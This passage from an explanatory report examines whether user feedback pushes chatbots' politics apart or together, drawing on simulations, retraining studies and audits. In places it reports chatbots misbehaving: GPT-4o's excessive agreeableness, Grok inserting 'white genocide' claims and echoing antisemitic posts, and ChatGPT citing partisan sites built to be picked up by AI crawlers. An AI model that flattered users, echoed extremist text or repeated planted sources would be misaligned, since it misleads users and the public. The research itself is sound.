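Growth is easier when people tend to stay with the same chatbot, because a political choice in one round also affects the audience in later ones. If people return to the same one of four chatbots with probability p, the loop gain is multiplied by 1 + (4p − 1)/3 under the same approximation. For the observed 71%, this factor is about 1.6, which lowers the threshold from 2.9 to 1.8. The two combinations with an α of about 2 would then pass it. But some people may return to a chatbot because they like its politics, which α already covers, so including both could count the same preference twice. Törnberg and colleagues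 left the tendency to return out of their main simulation because they wanted any growth to come only from sorting and feedback.

Even above the threshold, growth could be slow. With α at 4, a small difference increases by about 2% per round and takes roughly 30 rounds to double. The researchers don't say how long a round lasts, but they estimated η from the effect of a complete training run with a 90-to-10 audience. If a round is one such run, doubling would take about 30 of them. In that time, a company might replace the underlying model several times or change how it uses feedback.

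The estimate of η is also rough because it equates the margin of a survey answer with a position on the simulation's political scale. Both run from −1 to +1, but their units are not necessarily equal. If a consistently Democratic set of answers had an average margin well below 0.4, the training experiment would have moved the models a larger part of the way towards their audiences than the estimate suggests.

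### Separation without persuasion

The users' political positions never change in the simulation, so the chatbots diverge without persuading anyone. The small effect of stealth persuasion in the experiment by Velez and colleagues is therefore not evidence against this spiral.

For the same reason, the simulation can't show that the spiral would polarize the public. In the simulation, the differences between chatbots and between their audiences grow, but the opinions of the population as a whole don't change. A Democrat and a Republican who check the same claim might still get different answers, which would make it harder for them to agree on the facts even if neither became more partisan.

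Adding persuasion could have a moderating effect at first. In a version with only two chatbots and α at 4, the chatbots settle at about ±0.26 and their audiences average about ±0.31. Regularization keeps each chatbot closer to the centre than its typical user, so users who moved towards their chatbot's position would become more moderate. But like Burn-Murdoch's formula, a simple pull towards a chatbot's position leaves out how agreement can make people more extreme.

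The audience average of 0.31 in those two-chatbot figures is almost the same as the 0.32 of the 90-to-10 audiences in the training experiment. The experiment therefore tested conditions that might exist near the end of a successful spiral, while the gaps in actual choices are closer to those that might exist at the start.

### Would users notice the difference?

The simulated users know every chatbot's exact political position, whereas real users would have to notice the differences that training produces and let them affect which chatbot they use. Törnberg and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether they do, and suggest asking people to choose between the Democratic-trained and Republican-trained copies without telling them which is which.

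People may instead choose a chatbot by its reputation. Andrew Hall, in *AI's Political Architecture*, reports that Americans judged Grok's answers to contentious questions to be the most left-wing of the major models released by late summer 2025. Yet the people who asked Grok for fact-checks on X that year were mainly Republicans. According to *@Grok Is This True?*, Grok and Perplexity were both more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate. Grok's owner, Elon Musk, or the company's promises about Grok's politics may have attracted Republicans.

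If people choose a chatbot by its reputation and ignore its answers, further changes in those answers won't attract a more partisan audience, so the loop breaks. But the company would still receive one-sided feedback, perhaps for years, and could move its chatbot towards that audience's views. The chatbots would then diverge up to a limit, as they do with fixed audiences in the simulation. Grok's left-leaning answers could even gradually shift to match its conservative reputation.

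The most politically distinctive chatbots have fairly small audiences. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) found that 44% of US adults ever use ChatGPT and 24% use Gemini, compared with 8% for Grok and 6% for Claude. ChatGPT's large audience probably includes many people from both parties, so feedback from all its users would be less one-sided. A small chatbot's audience can more easily become partisan, but changes to that chatbot reach fewer people.

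Many people also use more than one chatbot. The shares for the seven chatbots in the Pew survey add up to 116% of adults, but only 49% use any chatbot, so the average user has tried at least two. Someone who uses both ChatGPT and Grok gives feedback to both, which would make the two audiences more alike. But if that person used ChatGPT for work and Grok only for politics, Grok's political feedback could be much more partisan than a survey of its users would suggest.

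## Can one widely shared model narrow the range of opinion?

Chatbots with politically different audiences may become less alike, but one model shared by people of all politics could narrow the range of opinion. It would learn its users' most common views and repeat them to everyone, including people who started out with other views. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue that this could end in lock-in, where the dominant views become entrenched.

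Their hypothesis depends on users counting the same evidence twice. Suppose someone tells a chatbot that rent control reduces the supply of housing, and the company trains the next version on conversations like theirs. When they ask the new version about rent control, its answer matches their view. They take this as independent support and become more confident, although the answer partly reflects what they and others like them already said. If the training data then includes their more confident statements, the next version's answers may express the view even more firmly.

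### The threshold for lock-in

Qiu and colleagues turned this idea into a mathematical model with N agents, one of which is a chatbot and the rest users. All of them try to estimate the same unknown number, and each makes a new, slightly inaccurate observation of it in every round. Users combine their own observations with the chatbot's latest estimate, and the chatbot combines its own observations with the users' estimates. Users don't talk to each other.

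The chatbot gives each user's estimate a weight of λ1, and each user gives the chatbot's estimate a weight of λ2. A weight of 1 means treating the other estimate as equally trustworthy as one's own, and a weight of 0 means ignoring it. Lock-in occurs if

(N − 1)λ1λ2 > 1

The left-hand side is a loop gain. One user's observation enters the chatbot's estimate with weight λ1, and the chatbot then passes it on to N − 1 users, who each give it weight λ2. After one round trip, the observation's total weight across those users is (N − 1)λ1λ2.

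With 100 users and one chatbot, N is 101. If both weights are 0.10, the gain is 100 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 1, exactly at the threshold. If both are 0.11, the gain is 1.21, and one observation becomes about 6.7 copies after ten round trips.

Above the threshold, the weight of these copies grows exponentially, while new observations arrive at a steady rate, so users become more and more confident in an estimate that new evidence can hardly change. Below the threshold, the weight of the copies shrinks and everyone's estimate approaches the true value. The researchers checked this by running 15 simulations at each of three gains, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. At 1.1, every simulation settled on a wrong value.

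The theorem shows that users have no chance of settling on exactly the true value, but it doesn't establish how far off they will be. If 100 users make independent errors, the average of their first observations is typically only a tenth as far from the truth as a single observation, so they could end up almost right but much too certain. A large error would be more likely if many users shared the same bias.

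### Does trust fall as the audience grows?

Qiu and colleagues describe the condition for lock-in as relatively weak, because 100 users and a chatbot need only a little trust in each other to meet it. But they caution that very large groups don't necessarily meet it, since people tend to trust each member of a larger group less. For example, a poll of 5 million people may influence a reader less than a private discussion with five friends.

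This caveat could change the conclusion. If both weights stayed at 0.10, a chatbot with 100 million users would have a gain of one million. But if the chatbot simply followed its users' average view, each user's weight would be 1/(N − 1), and the gain would equal λ2 regardless of the number of users. Lock-in would then require people to trust the chatbot more than themselves. Nobody has measured how these weights change as a real chatbot gains users.

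The theorem also extends to users with different levels of trust. This version multiplies λ1 by λ2 for each user and adds the products. Lock-in occurs if the total stays above 1 and the weights change slowly enough. People who ignore the chatbot add nothing to the total, and neither do people whose feedback the company never uses.

### From a factual quantity to political values

Some political disagreements are partly about facts, such as how many jobs a tax would eliminate, and the theorem could apply to those. But the question of whether abortion should be legal has no true value to observe, so the theorem can't show that users would reach a false answer.

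The same equations can still describe how a shared view gains weight if people's experiences and moral convictions take the place of observations, so that each person's own evidence points to a different answer. Above the threshold, the chatbot's view would eventually outweigh everyone's convictions, and users would end up with nearly the same opinion. Below it, they would keep some of their differences. The equations can therefore predict conformity in values, but not whether the shared view is a bad one.

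People may also give a chatbot's answers less weight on moral questions than on factual ones. Someone who accepts its estimate of job losses might still reject its view on abortion.

### A simulation with 100 language-model agents

Qiu and colleagues then simulated the process with beliefs written in ordinary language. GPT-4.1 Nano played 100 agents, whose initial beliefs came from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. The four topics were whether public discourse had become stupider since Donald Trump's 2016 election, whether population decline is good for young people, whether the Supreme Court's Citizens United ruling on campaign spending was the worst thing to happen to American politics, and whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not retiring from the court.

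The same model also played an "authority", which read all the agents' beliefs and sent back a combined statement. The researchers presented the authority to the agents as an expert, and the agents updated their beliefs according to how much they had been told to trust it. GPT-4.1 scored each belief from 0 to 1, with an extreme position at each end.

On all four topics, the agents' beliefs converged near one end of the scale, at about 0.1 or 0.9. In the simulation about Ginsburg, the agents started in two opposing groups, with an average belief close to 0.5. After 200 rounds, almost all were at about 0.9. The same pattern appeared in eight runs.

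Agents that only moved towards an average of 0.5 would have ended up at 0.5, so something else must have moved these agents to the extremes, perhaps the way GPT-4.1 Nano summarizes a mixture of views. The agents received no new evidence, and one model played every part. Real people would have other sources of information and might not trust the authority just because someone called it an expert.

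### Signs of narrowing in real conversations

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 people and GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 over about a year. They removed 97,809 conversations that looked automated. They then used a language model to list the concepts in the rest, and focused on the 2.5% most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

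They arranged the concepts in a tree, with related ones on the same branch, and measured how much of the tree typically lies between two randomly chosen concepts. A score of 1 means the concepts are unrelated, and 0 means they are identical. For example, in a hypothetical tree of a million concepts, the score would be 0.5 if every pair of concepts people mentioned shared a branch of only a thousand.

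Over the year, the diversity of value-laden concepts fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5, and both changes were statistically significant. Users may have moved some kinds of tasks from one model to the other, but the researchers doubted that this explained the difference for value-laden concepts.

They also tested whether the loss of diversity sped up when the site switched to a newer version of a model, as it might if newer versions learn from more recent human text and feedback. They used a regression kink design, which fits one curve to the data before a date and another to the data after it, then tests whether the slope changes abruptly. For instance, if diversity had been falling by 0.001 a month and began to fall by 0.003, the kink would be the extra 0.002. Most other influences should change gradually, so a sudden change in slope would suggest that the new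 version caused it.

For value-laden concepts, the trend turned downwards at all three switches with enough data. But this method is less reliable when the comparison is over time. An election campaign, a new school term or a change in who visits the site could alter the trend at about the same time as a switch, and no randomly chosen group of users kept the old version. Qiu and colleagues therefore call the results early-stage evidence.

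Even if a new version did cause a change, this would not show that the model had learned from its users. New versions also differ in ability and style, which could affect what people ask about.

To account for changes in who was using the site, the researchers compared the conversations of the most active 1% of users before and after each switch. The main estimate suggested a loss of diversity but was not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = .07). Five other estimates, which used different measures or selections of the data, also suggested a loss, and two of them were significant.

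All these measures count the subjects people mention, not their opinions. Two users who ask about abortion and religious freedom would look similar even if they disagreed about both. The WildChat results are therefore weak evidence of a narrower range of opinion.

### How bias passed from people to AI and back

Experiments can follow a bias more directly, although the best-known ones were not about politics. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) reported experiments with 1,401 people. In one, 50 people briefly saw groups of 12 faces and judged whether each group was more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time.

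The researchers trained an image-recognition model on these judgements, and its answer was "more sad" 65% of the time. A new group of people then judged faces and saw the model's answer after each judgement. They had chosen "more sad" 50% of the time before seeing any of its answers, but this rose to an average of 56% while they worked with the model, and to 61% by the last block of trials. They judged each set of faces before seeing the model's answer for it, so they had learned the bias and weren't just copying.

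The bias did not grow when people replaced the model in the chain. People changed their minds 33% of the time when the AI disagreed with them, but only 11% of the time when another person did. When they were led to believe that another person's answers came from an AI, they changed their minds 32% of the time, so people seem to give more weight to an answer if they think it came from an AI.

The model amplified the bias partly because people's judgements were inconsistent. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on random labels, 53% of which were "more sad", it chose "more sad" every time. If the faces don't help predict the labels, the best strategy is to always give the most common answer, even if its majority is small.

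A political chatbot could narrow the range of opinion if it always gave the answer that most users prefer. Even if only 53% of users preferred an answer, everyone would get it. But preference training doesn't have to work this way, because weak optimization changes the probabilities of different answers only gradually.

In the experiment with faces, an initial bias of about 3 percentage points led to a bias of about 6 points in the next group of people, a loop gain of roughly 2. That figure can't be applied to politics, because people weren't strongly attached to their opinions about the faces and the model gave them an answer in all 300 trials. In another experiment, people estimated what share of a cloud of dots was moving to the right. An algorithm that overestimated the share by 25 points moved their estimates by only about 2 points after 30 trials.

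Glickman and Sharot also found that accurate AI improved people's judgements. They did not test how long the effects lasted. Because they did not retrain the model on the later, more biased judgements, they did not test whether the bias would keep growing after one pass through the loop.

### When generated text becomes training data

A shared model can also influence later models through the text it writes. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that in August 2026, about 24% of the webpages that automated programs can collect contained text written or edited by AI. The figure was 27.5% for the least connected sites but 11.6% for the most central ones, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive. A developer that relies on well-known sites would therefore train on less AI-written or AI-edited text. Some of this text may also express the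 opinions of the people who used AI to edit it.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification*, repeatedly trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on its own writing to see how this could affect its politics. They began with 1,518 real US news articles, divided equally between left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The model wrote an article for each real one, and they trained the next version on these. They continued for ten rounds and used a classifier to label each article's slant.

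After the model was trained on the balanced set of real articles, 53.7% of the articles it wrote leaned right. This share peaked at 67.6% in the sixth round and then levelled off. The share of centrist articles stayed at about 35%, so the additional right-leaning articles replaced left-leaning ones. In one example, later versions of an article about Trump's immigration policy replaced "undocumented" with "illegal" and dropped the original's criticisms.

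The text was also largely incoherent by the tenth round, so few people would want to read it or use it as training data. When Wang and colleagues put 10% of the real articles back in each round, the quality held up and the right-leaning share ended at only about 42%.

Mixing in real articles failed as a remedy when those articles were themselves one-sided. In a second experiment, the researchers trained GPT-2 only on centrist articles. The centrist share of its output grew from 72.9% to 88.2%, even with 10% real articles in each round of retraining. Retraining could thus narrow the range of political writing by amplifying a centrist framing, without making a model more partisan.

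Research on gender shows a similar pattern. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) reports that the gap in how well a model recognized men's and women's occupations grew from 10 points to between 14 and 20 with repeated training on generated text. The gap usually grew before the model's general knowledge declined much. With human-written text, it stayed between about 11 and 13.

Newer models often don't amplify their own traits in this way. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models traits such as superstitious optimism, cynicism about human nature and sycophancy, then repeatedly trained new copies on text written by the previous ones. A trait grew by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale in only 12 of 270 trials with generated documents. Usually it stayed the same or faded. When it grew, the text tended to become less coherent, as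 it had with GPT-2.

Preference training was the exception. The researchers used DPO to train each version to prefer the latest model's answers over the original model's. When each version continued from the last, traits grew over a wide range of settings, and the answers often remained fairly coherent. Most of this growth disappeared when they restarted training from the original model each time.

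Roe and colleagues didn't test political traits, and their datasets were tiny compared with pretraining datasets. Still, their results suggest that user feedback may be a more dangerous route than generated text, at least if a company keeps training the same model.

Removing AI-written pages from the training data would not necessarily break the loop either. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) points out that some "human" data comes from people whose behaviour AI has already influenced. Someone might adopt a chatbot's view of rent control and then write an essay about it without AI help. A filter would correctly classify the essay as human-written, but the essay would not be evidence of what people would have thought without the chatbot.

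### Citing an AI-written source or learning from it

A chatbot can also use AI-written text that it finds in a web search. This affects the answer it is writing but doesn't change the model, so the text's influence ends if the page disappears or the search engine stops returning it. Training on AI-written text does change the model, so the effect can last for years and appear in answers that cite no sources.

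There is good evidence that chatbots cite AI-generated sources. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. A detection tool classified about 16% of the sources they cited as AI-generated, and the share was highest for questions about the environment.

Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written entirely by Grok, could have more political influence than an ordinary AI-written page. Its developer, xAI, launched it in October 2025 as a more neutral alternative to Wikipedia. In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) had Grok, Claude, Mistral and DeepSeek judge both encyclopedias' articles about 1,394 politicians. The models rated 39% of Grokipedia's articles and 29.7% of Wikipedia's as biased, and even Grok judged Grokipedia the less neutral of the two. Grokipedia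 favoured politicians on the economic right and was less favourable to socially liberal ones, whom Wikipedia favoured.

These ratings depend on the judge. Claude rated 25% of the articles neutral, while DeepSeek rated 87% neutral. The comparison between the two encyclopedias is more reliable than either percentage because all four judges agreed on it.

Vlahos and colleagues mention reports that other companies' chatbots cite Grokipedia, and they raise the possibility that future models will learn from it, but they tested neither. No known study shows that another company's model has acquired political views by training on Grokipedia. Researchers could look for this by turning off a model's web search and asking it about claims that appear only in Grokipedia.

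Earlier research they cite describes Grokipedia as a "synthetic derivative" of Wikipedia that differs from it most on political and controversial subjects. If a model were trained on both, its data would often contain the same information twice, as if two independent sources agreed. This would be the kind of double counting Qiu and colleagues describe, but between documents instead of people.

### When to expect convergence or separation

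Qiu and colleagues predict that people who share a model will become more alike, while Törnberg and colleagues predict that models with different audiences will separate. These predictions start from different assumptions, so both could be right in different circumstances.

| | Favours convergence | Favours separation |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of chatbot | People of all politics use the same one | People choose one that suits their politics |
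| Feedback | The company pools it across political groups | Each company learns mainly from its own one-sided audience |
| Answers | Everyone gets much the same answer | The chatbot adapts its answers to each user's politics |
| Trust | People see the chatbot as an independent authority | People trust only a chatbot from their own side |
| Training text | Companies train on the same webpages | Companies choose sources with different slants |

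Several current conditions favour convergence. ChatGPT has by far the largest audience in the United States, and in the Princeton audit, memory moved its answers only slightly towards each user's party. But these conditions don't make lock-in likely, because if training follows the average user's view, lock-in requires people to trust the chatbot more than themselves. Most experiments on political persuasion found much smaller effects than that level of trust would produce.

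A shared chatbot can draw its users' views closer together even if it never learns from them, as Burn-Murdoch's analysis illustrates.

Personalization makes it less likely that everyone will reach the same view, but lock-in can still happen. Qiu and colleagues argue that personalization replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones. With a single user, the threshold for lock-in becomes λ1λ2 = 1. A sycophantic chatbot that gave the user's opinion twice the weight of its own evidence would reach this threshold if the user trusted the chatbot half as much as themselves. Different users could then become fixed in different opinions.

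Opinions can also converge within each side while the two sides stay equally far apart. Suppose four people have positions of −6, −4, 4 and 6, and the two on each side share a chatbot. If each pair settles on its own average, the positions become −5, −5, 5 and 5. The average distance between the sides is still 10, but there are now two opinions instead of four. Comparing only the two sides' averages would not reveal this change, so researchers would also need to measure disagreement within each chatbot's audience.

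## Have deployed chatbots shifted politically because of their users?

Experiments and simulations show how feedback could move a chatbot's politics. If this has happened in a real product, successive versions should have moved towards their users' politics, and only after those users' feedback entered training. A chatbot with mostly Republican users should have moved right relative to one with mostly Democratic users. The change should remain when auditors remove the system prompt and turn off web search, because training on feedback alters the model itself.

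Comparing chatbots helps separate the audience's influence from causes that affect every company. Suppose a chatbot with a mostly Republican audience moves 5 points to the right between two versions, while one with a mixed audience moves 3 points over the same months. News events or a new law could explain the 3 points they share. The other 2 points could come from the difference in audiences or from any other difference between the two companies.

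No known audit has made this comparison using records of the feedback that companies trained on. Most of the public evidence comes from tests of chatbots' answers, which can show that a chatbot changed but rarely why it changed.

### Audits over time

Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested seven chatbots on two quizzes, the 62-question Political Compass and a 16-question one from Pew. It used David Rozado's wording and compared the results with those he had published in 2024. Grok had moved noticeably to the right on the Political Compass. The other mainstream chatbots, including ChatGPT, still leaned left when they answered, and Brookings found no evidence that they had become meaningfully more conservative.

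This is weak evidence against a strong effect of pooled feedback on ChatGPT. If its users resemble the public and give higher ratings to answers they agree with, their ratings should have moved its left-leaning default towards the centre. But the people who rate answers may be further left than the public, or their ratings may have made ChatGPT mirror each user's views more instead of shifting its default.

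Brookings also found that Claude Sonnet 4 regularly answered the quiz questions, while its successor, Sonnet 4.5, refused far more often. Brookings suggests that Anthropic had added safeguards. Such a change could look like a political shift in an audit that scored only completed answers. A score can also change if a new version infers something different about the user.

The most detailed record covers the 2024 US presidential election. From July to November, Sarah Cen and other researchers put more than 12,000 prompts to 12 models almost every day, collecting over 16 million responses. According to MIT CSAIL's *Peering inside political AI*, some answers changed abruptly, even in models without web access on settings meant to make their answers repeatable. Some changes coincided with version updates, and others had no visible explanation.

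An abrupt political change doesn't rule out user feedback, because retraining on that feedback takes effect all at once when the company releases a new version. But the same release can also bring new pretraining data, different paid raters and new safety rules. An abrupt change without a known update could come from an edit to the chatbot's instructions or an unannounced change to the model.

Other changes followed the news. After Kamala Harris became the Democratic nominee on 5 August, the models associated Joe Biden less strongly with nearly every trait except "incompetent". "Charismatic" and "compassionate" shifted mostly to Harris, but "competent" and "trustworthy" shifted towards Donald Trump. The researchers don't claim that the nomination caused this. Still, an auditor who compared only July with November could have mistaken the change of candidate for a change in the models' politics.

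### Where chatbots stood in 2026

By mid-2026, most major chatbots still leaned left by default. The Washington Post's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) tested six models with questions from the study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall. The models had to answer in 30 words or fewer, and a reporter recorded whether each answer presented left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. OpenAI's model presented only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93% of its answers, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

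Thirty words leave little room for two positions, so the test may show which side a model leaves out when it has to be brief. Anthropic objected that Claude usually has more space for context. OpenAI said it could not replicate the findings, and Google could not reproduce Gemini's one-sided answers. The results are unlikely to be due to chance, because the Post asked every question five times and the proportions stayed fairly stable. But the earlier study allowed longer answers and had members of the public judge them, so comparing the two studies would not show how the models changed between them.

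In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave 26 models three political questionnaires, ten times each. About 96% of the models fell in the left-wing, socially libertarian quarter of the Political Compass. Rewording the instructions made little difference.

The three questionnaires gave mostly similar results on economics but not on social issues. The Political Compass score for authoritarianism had almost no correlation (0.03) with another questionnaire's score for the same trait, but a correlation of 0.72 with that questionnaire's score for cultural views. A new version of a chatbot could therefore appear to have shifted on state authority when only its answers about, say, traditional families had changed. The models' political scores also did not significantly predict their errors in judging the slant of 1,063 news articles, so a shift on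 a questionnaire may not carry over to other tasks.

Anthropic's test produced a different ranking from the Post's. It scores how evenly a model treats paired requests from left-leaning and right-leaning perspectives. Briefly's *Anthropic's bot bias test shows Grok and Gemini are more "evenhanded"* reports scores of 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for two Claude models, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. A model can score well on this test and still favour the left when the user hasn't taken a side.

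Forum AI, a company led by Meta's former head of news partnerships, asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. According to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error, and 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Because the 90% figure combines all three problems, it doesn't show how many answers were biased or in which direction.

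The results differ most for Arya, a chatbot from the right-wing social media company Gab. Brookings placed it furthest right of all the chatbots on the Political Compass, while the Post found that it gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones. Gab may have changed the model between the tests. The Post also connected to each model directly and supplied its own system prompt, which may have replaced the instructions that make Arya conservative in Gab's product.

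### What changed Grok

Grok seems the most likely chatbot to have a partisan feedback loop. The people who asked it for fact-checks on X in 2025 were mainly Republicans, and its developer may use their ratings to improve it. But Elon Musk, who controls the company, has also tried to move Grok to the right, so either his efforts or user feedback could explain any shift in that direction.

The best-documented political shifts in chatbots came from changes to their instructions. In May 2025, Grok inserted claims about "white genocide" into unrelated conversations. Its developer, xAI, blamed an unauthorized change to the system prompt that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI's explanation did not mention users' ratings. The company then began publishing Grok's system prompts.

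Two months later, an X user asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilization, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk replied, "Sorry for this idiotic response. Will fix in the morning." The next day, a new version named low birth rates instead. Brookings also cites a New York Times analysis that compared the May and July versions of Grok on the same political questions. More than half of the answers had moved to the right, especially those about government and the economy.

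Brookings considers fine-tuning the most likely cause of Grok's shift. An edited system prompt could also explain the one-day turnaround, because it requires no training. Either way, the new answer about Western civilization followed one powerful user's complaint, and there is no sign that ordinary users' ratings contributed.

In June 2025, Musk invited people on X to reply with "divisive facts" for training Grok, by which he meant claims that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true". This is the closest publicly known case to a partisan audience deliberately shaping a chatbot's training. However, the replies were not ratings of Grok's answers, and it is not publicly known which, if any, xAI used.

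Posts on X can also affect Grok's answers without any training, because Grok searches them for information, as Reuters Institute's *Grok's responses to questions on the German elections were mostly accurate* (2025) explains. In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. xAI blamed an update, active for 16 hours, that included instructions to reflect the tone and context of the posts Grok was answering. Grok had echoed extremist posts in the same threads. Users' politics influenced these answers, but xAI described the fault as separate from the underlying language model, and removing the instructions was enough to correct it.

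Searching X can pull Grok to the left rather than the right. In *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) compared a version of Grok 4.1 Fast that searched only the web with one that also searched X during Japan's February 2026 election. Adding X raised the share of recommendations for Reiwa Shinsengumi, a radical left party, by 1.9 percentage points and lowered the share for the conservative Liberal Democratic Party by 1.4 points.

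Audits of Grok disagree about where these changes have left it.

| Source | What the test measured | Result for Grok |
|---|---|---|
| Brookings | Answers to the Political Compass | Further right than in 2024 |
| Brookings | Answers to Pew's quiz | "Establishment liberal" |
| Briefly | Treatment of paired left and right requests | 96% even-handed |
| New York Times analysis, cited by Brookings | Same political questions put to the May and July 2025 versions | More than half of the answers moved right |
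| Schaul | Arguments in 30-word answers | More right-leaning answers than any other model, but left-leaning ones more often |

Some of these results are compatible, because Grok can be to the right of its competitors and still favour the left more often than the right. The tests also covered different versions and topics.

The Post's method comes closest to detecting feedback-driven change, because the Post tested the models without personalization and with the same short instructions. By that measure, Grok did not lean right by default by June 2026, despite any pressure from a Republican audience. Such pressure could still have moved Grok rightward from a position further left, but the Post couldn't check this because it had no earlier version to compare.

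### Other causes of a political lean

Pretraining text is a likely reason so many chatbots lean the same way. OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek have different owners and audiences, yet the Post found that both companies' models gave mostly left-leaning answers. Brookings attributes the lean partly to text from Reddit and Wikipedia. Ceren Budak, a University of Michigan researcher quoted by Schaul, says training data tends to reflect the values of people in rich, educated, Western democracies. Chatbots may also resemble one another because some developers train on other companies' chatbot answers. These causes explain a shared lean better than they explain a change in one chatbot, unless its developer also changed the training text.

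The influence of paid raters is harder to separate from that of users. A company can train a reward model on both groups' judgements, and outsiders see only the resulting chatbot. If the company hired raters with different politics or gave its raters new instructions, the next version could move left or right even if users' feedback stayed the same.

Companies' written principles may also change under political pressure. The Trump administration has told federal agencies to buy AI models that are "ideologically neutral". *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* describes guidance under which developers should not build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A company following this guidance might make its chatbot's default answers more neutral while allowing more partisan answers on request. The chatbot would then adapt more to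 users' politics, much as if it had learned to from their ratings.

### Partisan sources in chatbot search

A chatbot that searches the web can change its political answers without a new model or system prompt. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) reported on a network of sites of unknown origin that promoted candidates in competitive House races. According to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026), NPR put 37 questions to ChatGPT and Gemini in October. ChatGPT cited the network in 19 answers. Gemini never did, but it declined to answer seven questions.

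One site, the Kalamazoo Beacon, had published 16 stories, all about the Democratic candidate Sean McCann. ChatGPT cited the site when it listed McCann first among candidates who cared about affordability. The network's sites explicitly allowed AI companies' crawlers, and many articles used a question-and-answer format. NPR asked most questions only once, so the exact share of answers citing the network is uncertain. But after OpenAI responded to NPR's findings, reporters repeated one question five times, and ChatGPT cited the Beacon every time.

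The network's operator had set up all of its sites on 15 September, about five weeks before the test, which is too recent for pretraining to be a likely explanation. An auditor who tested ChatGPT in August and again in October could therefore have recorded a shift to the left that was unrelated to users' ratings and might disappear if the sites did.

But the sources a chatbot cites don't always determine its political lean. Truth Search, a chatbot on Donald Trump's social network Truth Social, cited only conservative outlets in the Brookings test but still scored on the left in both quizzes. Many of the cited articles had little to do with the questions, so they may not have affected the answers much.

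The Japanese election study shows how hard it is to separate the effects of search from those of training. Miyazaki and Hall gave five models 36,300 profiles of invented voters and asked which of 11 parties each voter should choose. If the voter opposed amending the constitution, the chance that a model recommended the Japanese Communist Party rose by 37 to 98 percentage points, even though two other parties held the same position. Miyazaki and Hall suggest that the Communist Party benefits from having an open website with its own newspaper, while major news organizations block AI crawlers.

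Their other results weaken this explanation. Grok without X search drew mainly on national newspapers, yet opposing the amendment raised its Communist recommendations by 97 points. The increase was 66 points for GPT-5 Mini, which relied more on party websites.

The researchers also tested newer models in March with web search on and off. Left-wing opinions raised GPT-5.4's Communist recommendations by 56 points with search and 60 without, and Claude Opus 4.6's by 43 and 42, so search can't be the main cause in those models. They may have learned from the party's website during pretraining, or they may associate left-wing opinions with a well-known left-wing party. The effect was much weaker without search in two older models, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so retrieval may matter more for some models than for others.

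User feedback could influence which sources a chatbot favours, but the available evidence doesn't show that it has. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) analysed more than 24,000 conversations on a site where people compare AI search systems. News citations leaned liberal, but the lean of the cited outlets did not significantly affect users' satisfaction. Training on those preferences would therefore do little overall to shift a chatbot's citations left or right. Liberals and conservatives might have opposite preferences that cancel out in the combined data.

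### Company records that could identify the cause

Nobody has publicly traced a partisan shift in a deployed chatbot to its users' ratings. OpenAI said that user feedback probably contributed to GPT-4o's excessive agreeableness in 2025, but it published no measurement of the model's political answers. Grok's instructions and Musk's decisions better explain its documented changes. User feedback may have contributed to other changes, but outsiders can't separate its effect from the effects of everything else a company alters.

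In May 2026, members of Congress asked AI companies which data they use to train and refine their models, how they correct partisan information about candidates, and whether they have audited their models, according to Office of Rep. Lawler's *Joint Letter to AI Companies on Election* (2026). To identify the effect of users, researchers would need more specific records:

- a dated log of changes to the model, system prompt, safety rules and search system
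- the user ratings and conversations that entered each training run, with the weight the company gave them
- the instructions for paid raters and, where known, the political make-up of both raters and users
- access to old versions, so that researchers can put the same questions to all of them with search and memory turned off

If a company made several changes at once, even a complete log would not be enough to tell their effects apart. The company could isolate the effect of user feedback by training two copies of a model that differ only in whether their training includes it. If the copy with feedback moved towards its users' politics, the difference between the copies would measure the users' effect on that version. To test for a feedback loop, the company would then have to release each copy to a random group of users and see whether the two groups' later feedback differed politically.

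## What could weaken the loop, and what would it cost?

The effects of the links multiply, so halving any one of them halves the loop gain. This matters most when the loop is strong. If the gain falls from 0.9 to 0.45, an initial shift of 1 unit settles at about 1.8 units instead of 10. If it falls from 0.1 to 0.05, the total barely changes. In both cases the original 1 unit remains, so weakening the loop doesn't remove a lean that a company built in.

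### Subtracting a penalty for agreement

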